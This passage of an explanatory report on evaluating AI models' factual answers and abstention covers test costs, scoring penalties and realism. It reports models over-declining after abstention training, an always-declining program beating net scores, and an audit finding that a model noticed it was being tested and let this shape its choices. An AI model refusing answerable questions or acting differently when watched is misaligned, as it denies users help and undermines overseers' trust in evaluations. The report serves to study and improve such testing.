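Collecting the models' answers is cheap, even for seven versions. *Reproducing the experiments*, the instructions for the SimpleQA tests by Kalai and colleagues, lists a total cost of $2,778.56 for four models. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice under each of five prompts. That makes about 173,000 answers in all, at 1.6 cents each including consistency checks and grading. The worked example needs 4,700 answers per model, plus 500 if the tester collects confidence ratings, so it would cost under $100 per model at the same average price. The price varies a lot by model, though, and Grok 4 cost about six times as much as Claude Opus 4.5 in those tests.

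The code also stores every answer, so a tester can rescore the answers to the bare questions under a new penalty without paying to run them again. People's time is likely to be the larger expense. Two people who each label 300 responses at one a minute will spend ten hours in total, not counting the time needed to write and check the questions.

### Blanket refusal

A test that lets models decline can reward them for refusing everything if it reports only a net score. With a penalty of 3, F's answers to the bare questions average −0.32 points, so a program that always declined would beat F with a score of 0. The full table would show that this program had no right answers and no coverage.

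Including a few easy questions that any useful model should answer reveals excessive abstention sooner, since declining those is plainly a mistake. Wen and colleagues found that training models on examples of abstention can make them decline questions they should answer, although training on preferences between responses can reduce this. A developer who tracks only wrong answers during abstention training wouldn't notice that the model was declining too often.

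### Realism

Only the bare version, or whatever prompt a product uses, estimates what users experience. The other versions help explain that result. Rudd and colleagues suggest comparing test scores with surveys of user satisfaction. If the scores are high but users are unhappy, the questions probably don't represent real use.

A harder problem is that models may notice they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

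Those audits put models in staged situations, which may be easier to recognize than a plain factual question. A bare question about a turtle's color looks much the same in a test as in ordinary use, but a stated penalty suggests an exam. To measure the difference, the tester can place some of the same questions inside ordinary requests, such as a draft email that needs a date filled in, and compare the abstention rates.

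### The demand for a single number

A single figure can mislead, though buyers and journalists want one and a ranking requires one. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis's main index and 15th on how rarely it answers wrongly instead of declining. Both rankings were accurate, but seeing only one would have given readers the wrong idea of the model.

Any single score depends on how heavily the tester penalizes wrong answers. With abstaining allowed, F has 275 right and 100 wrong, and G has 225 right and 75 wrong. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, F's total is $275-100L$ and G's is $225-75L$, so F leads when $L$ is below 2 and G leads when it is above 2. A tester who has to publish one number should state the penalty and print the counts beside the score, so that readers can recalculate it with a different penalty.

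Some evidence suggests that the penalty for wrong answers should be above zero even when users are free to ignore the model. Marcoccia and colleagues chose film questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and offered its advice to some participants. When no money was at stake, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without access to the advice and 9.2% with it. In one of the experiments, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without access and 76 with it. A model that had said "I don't know" would probably have left people closer to 27.5%. Because the questions were chosen to make the model fail, the experiments don't show whether AI advice helps overall, but they do suggest that a wrong answer can leave users worse off than no answer.
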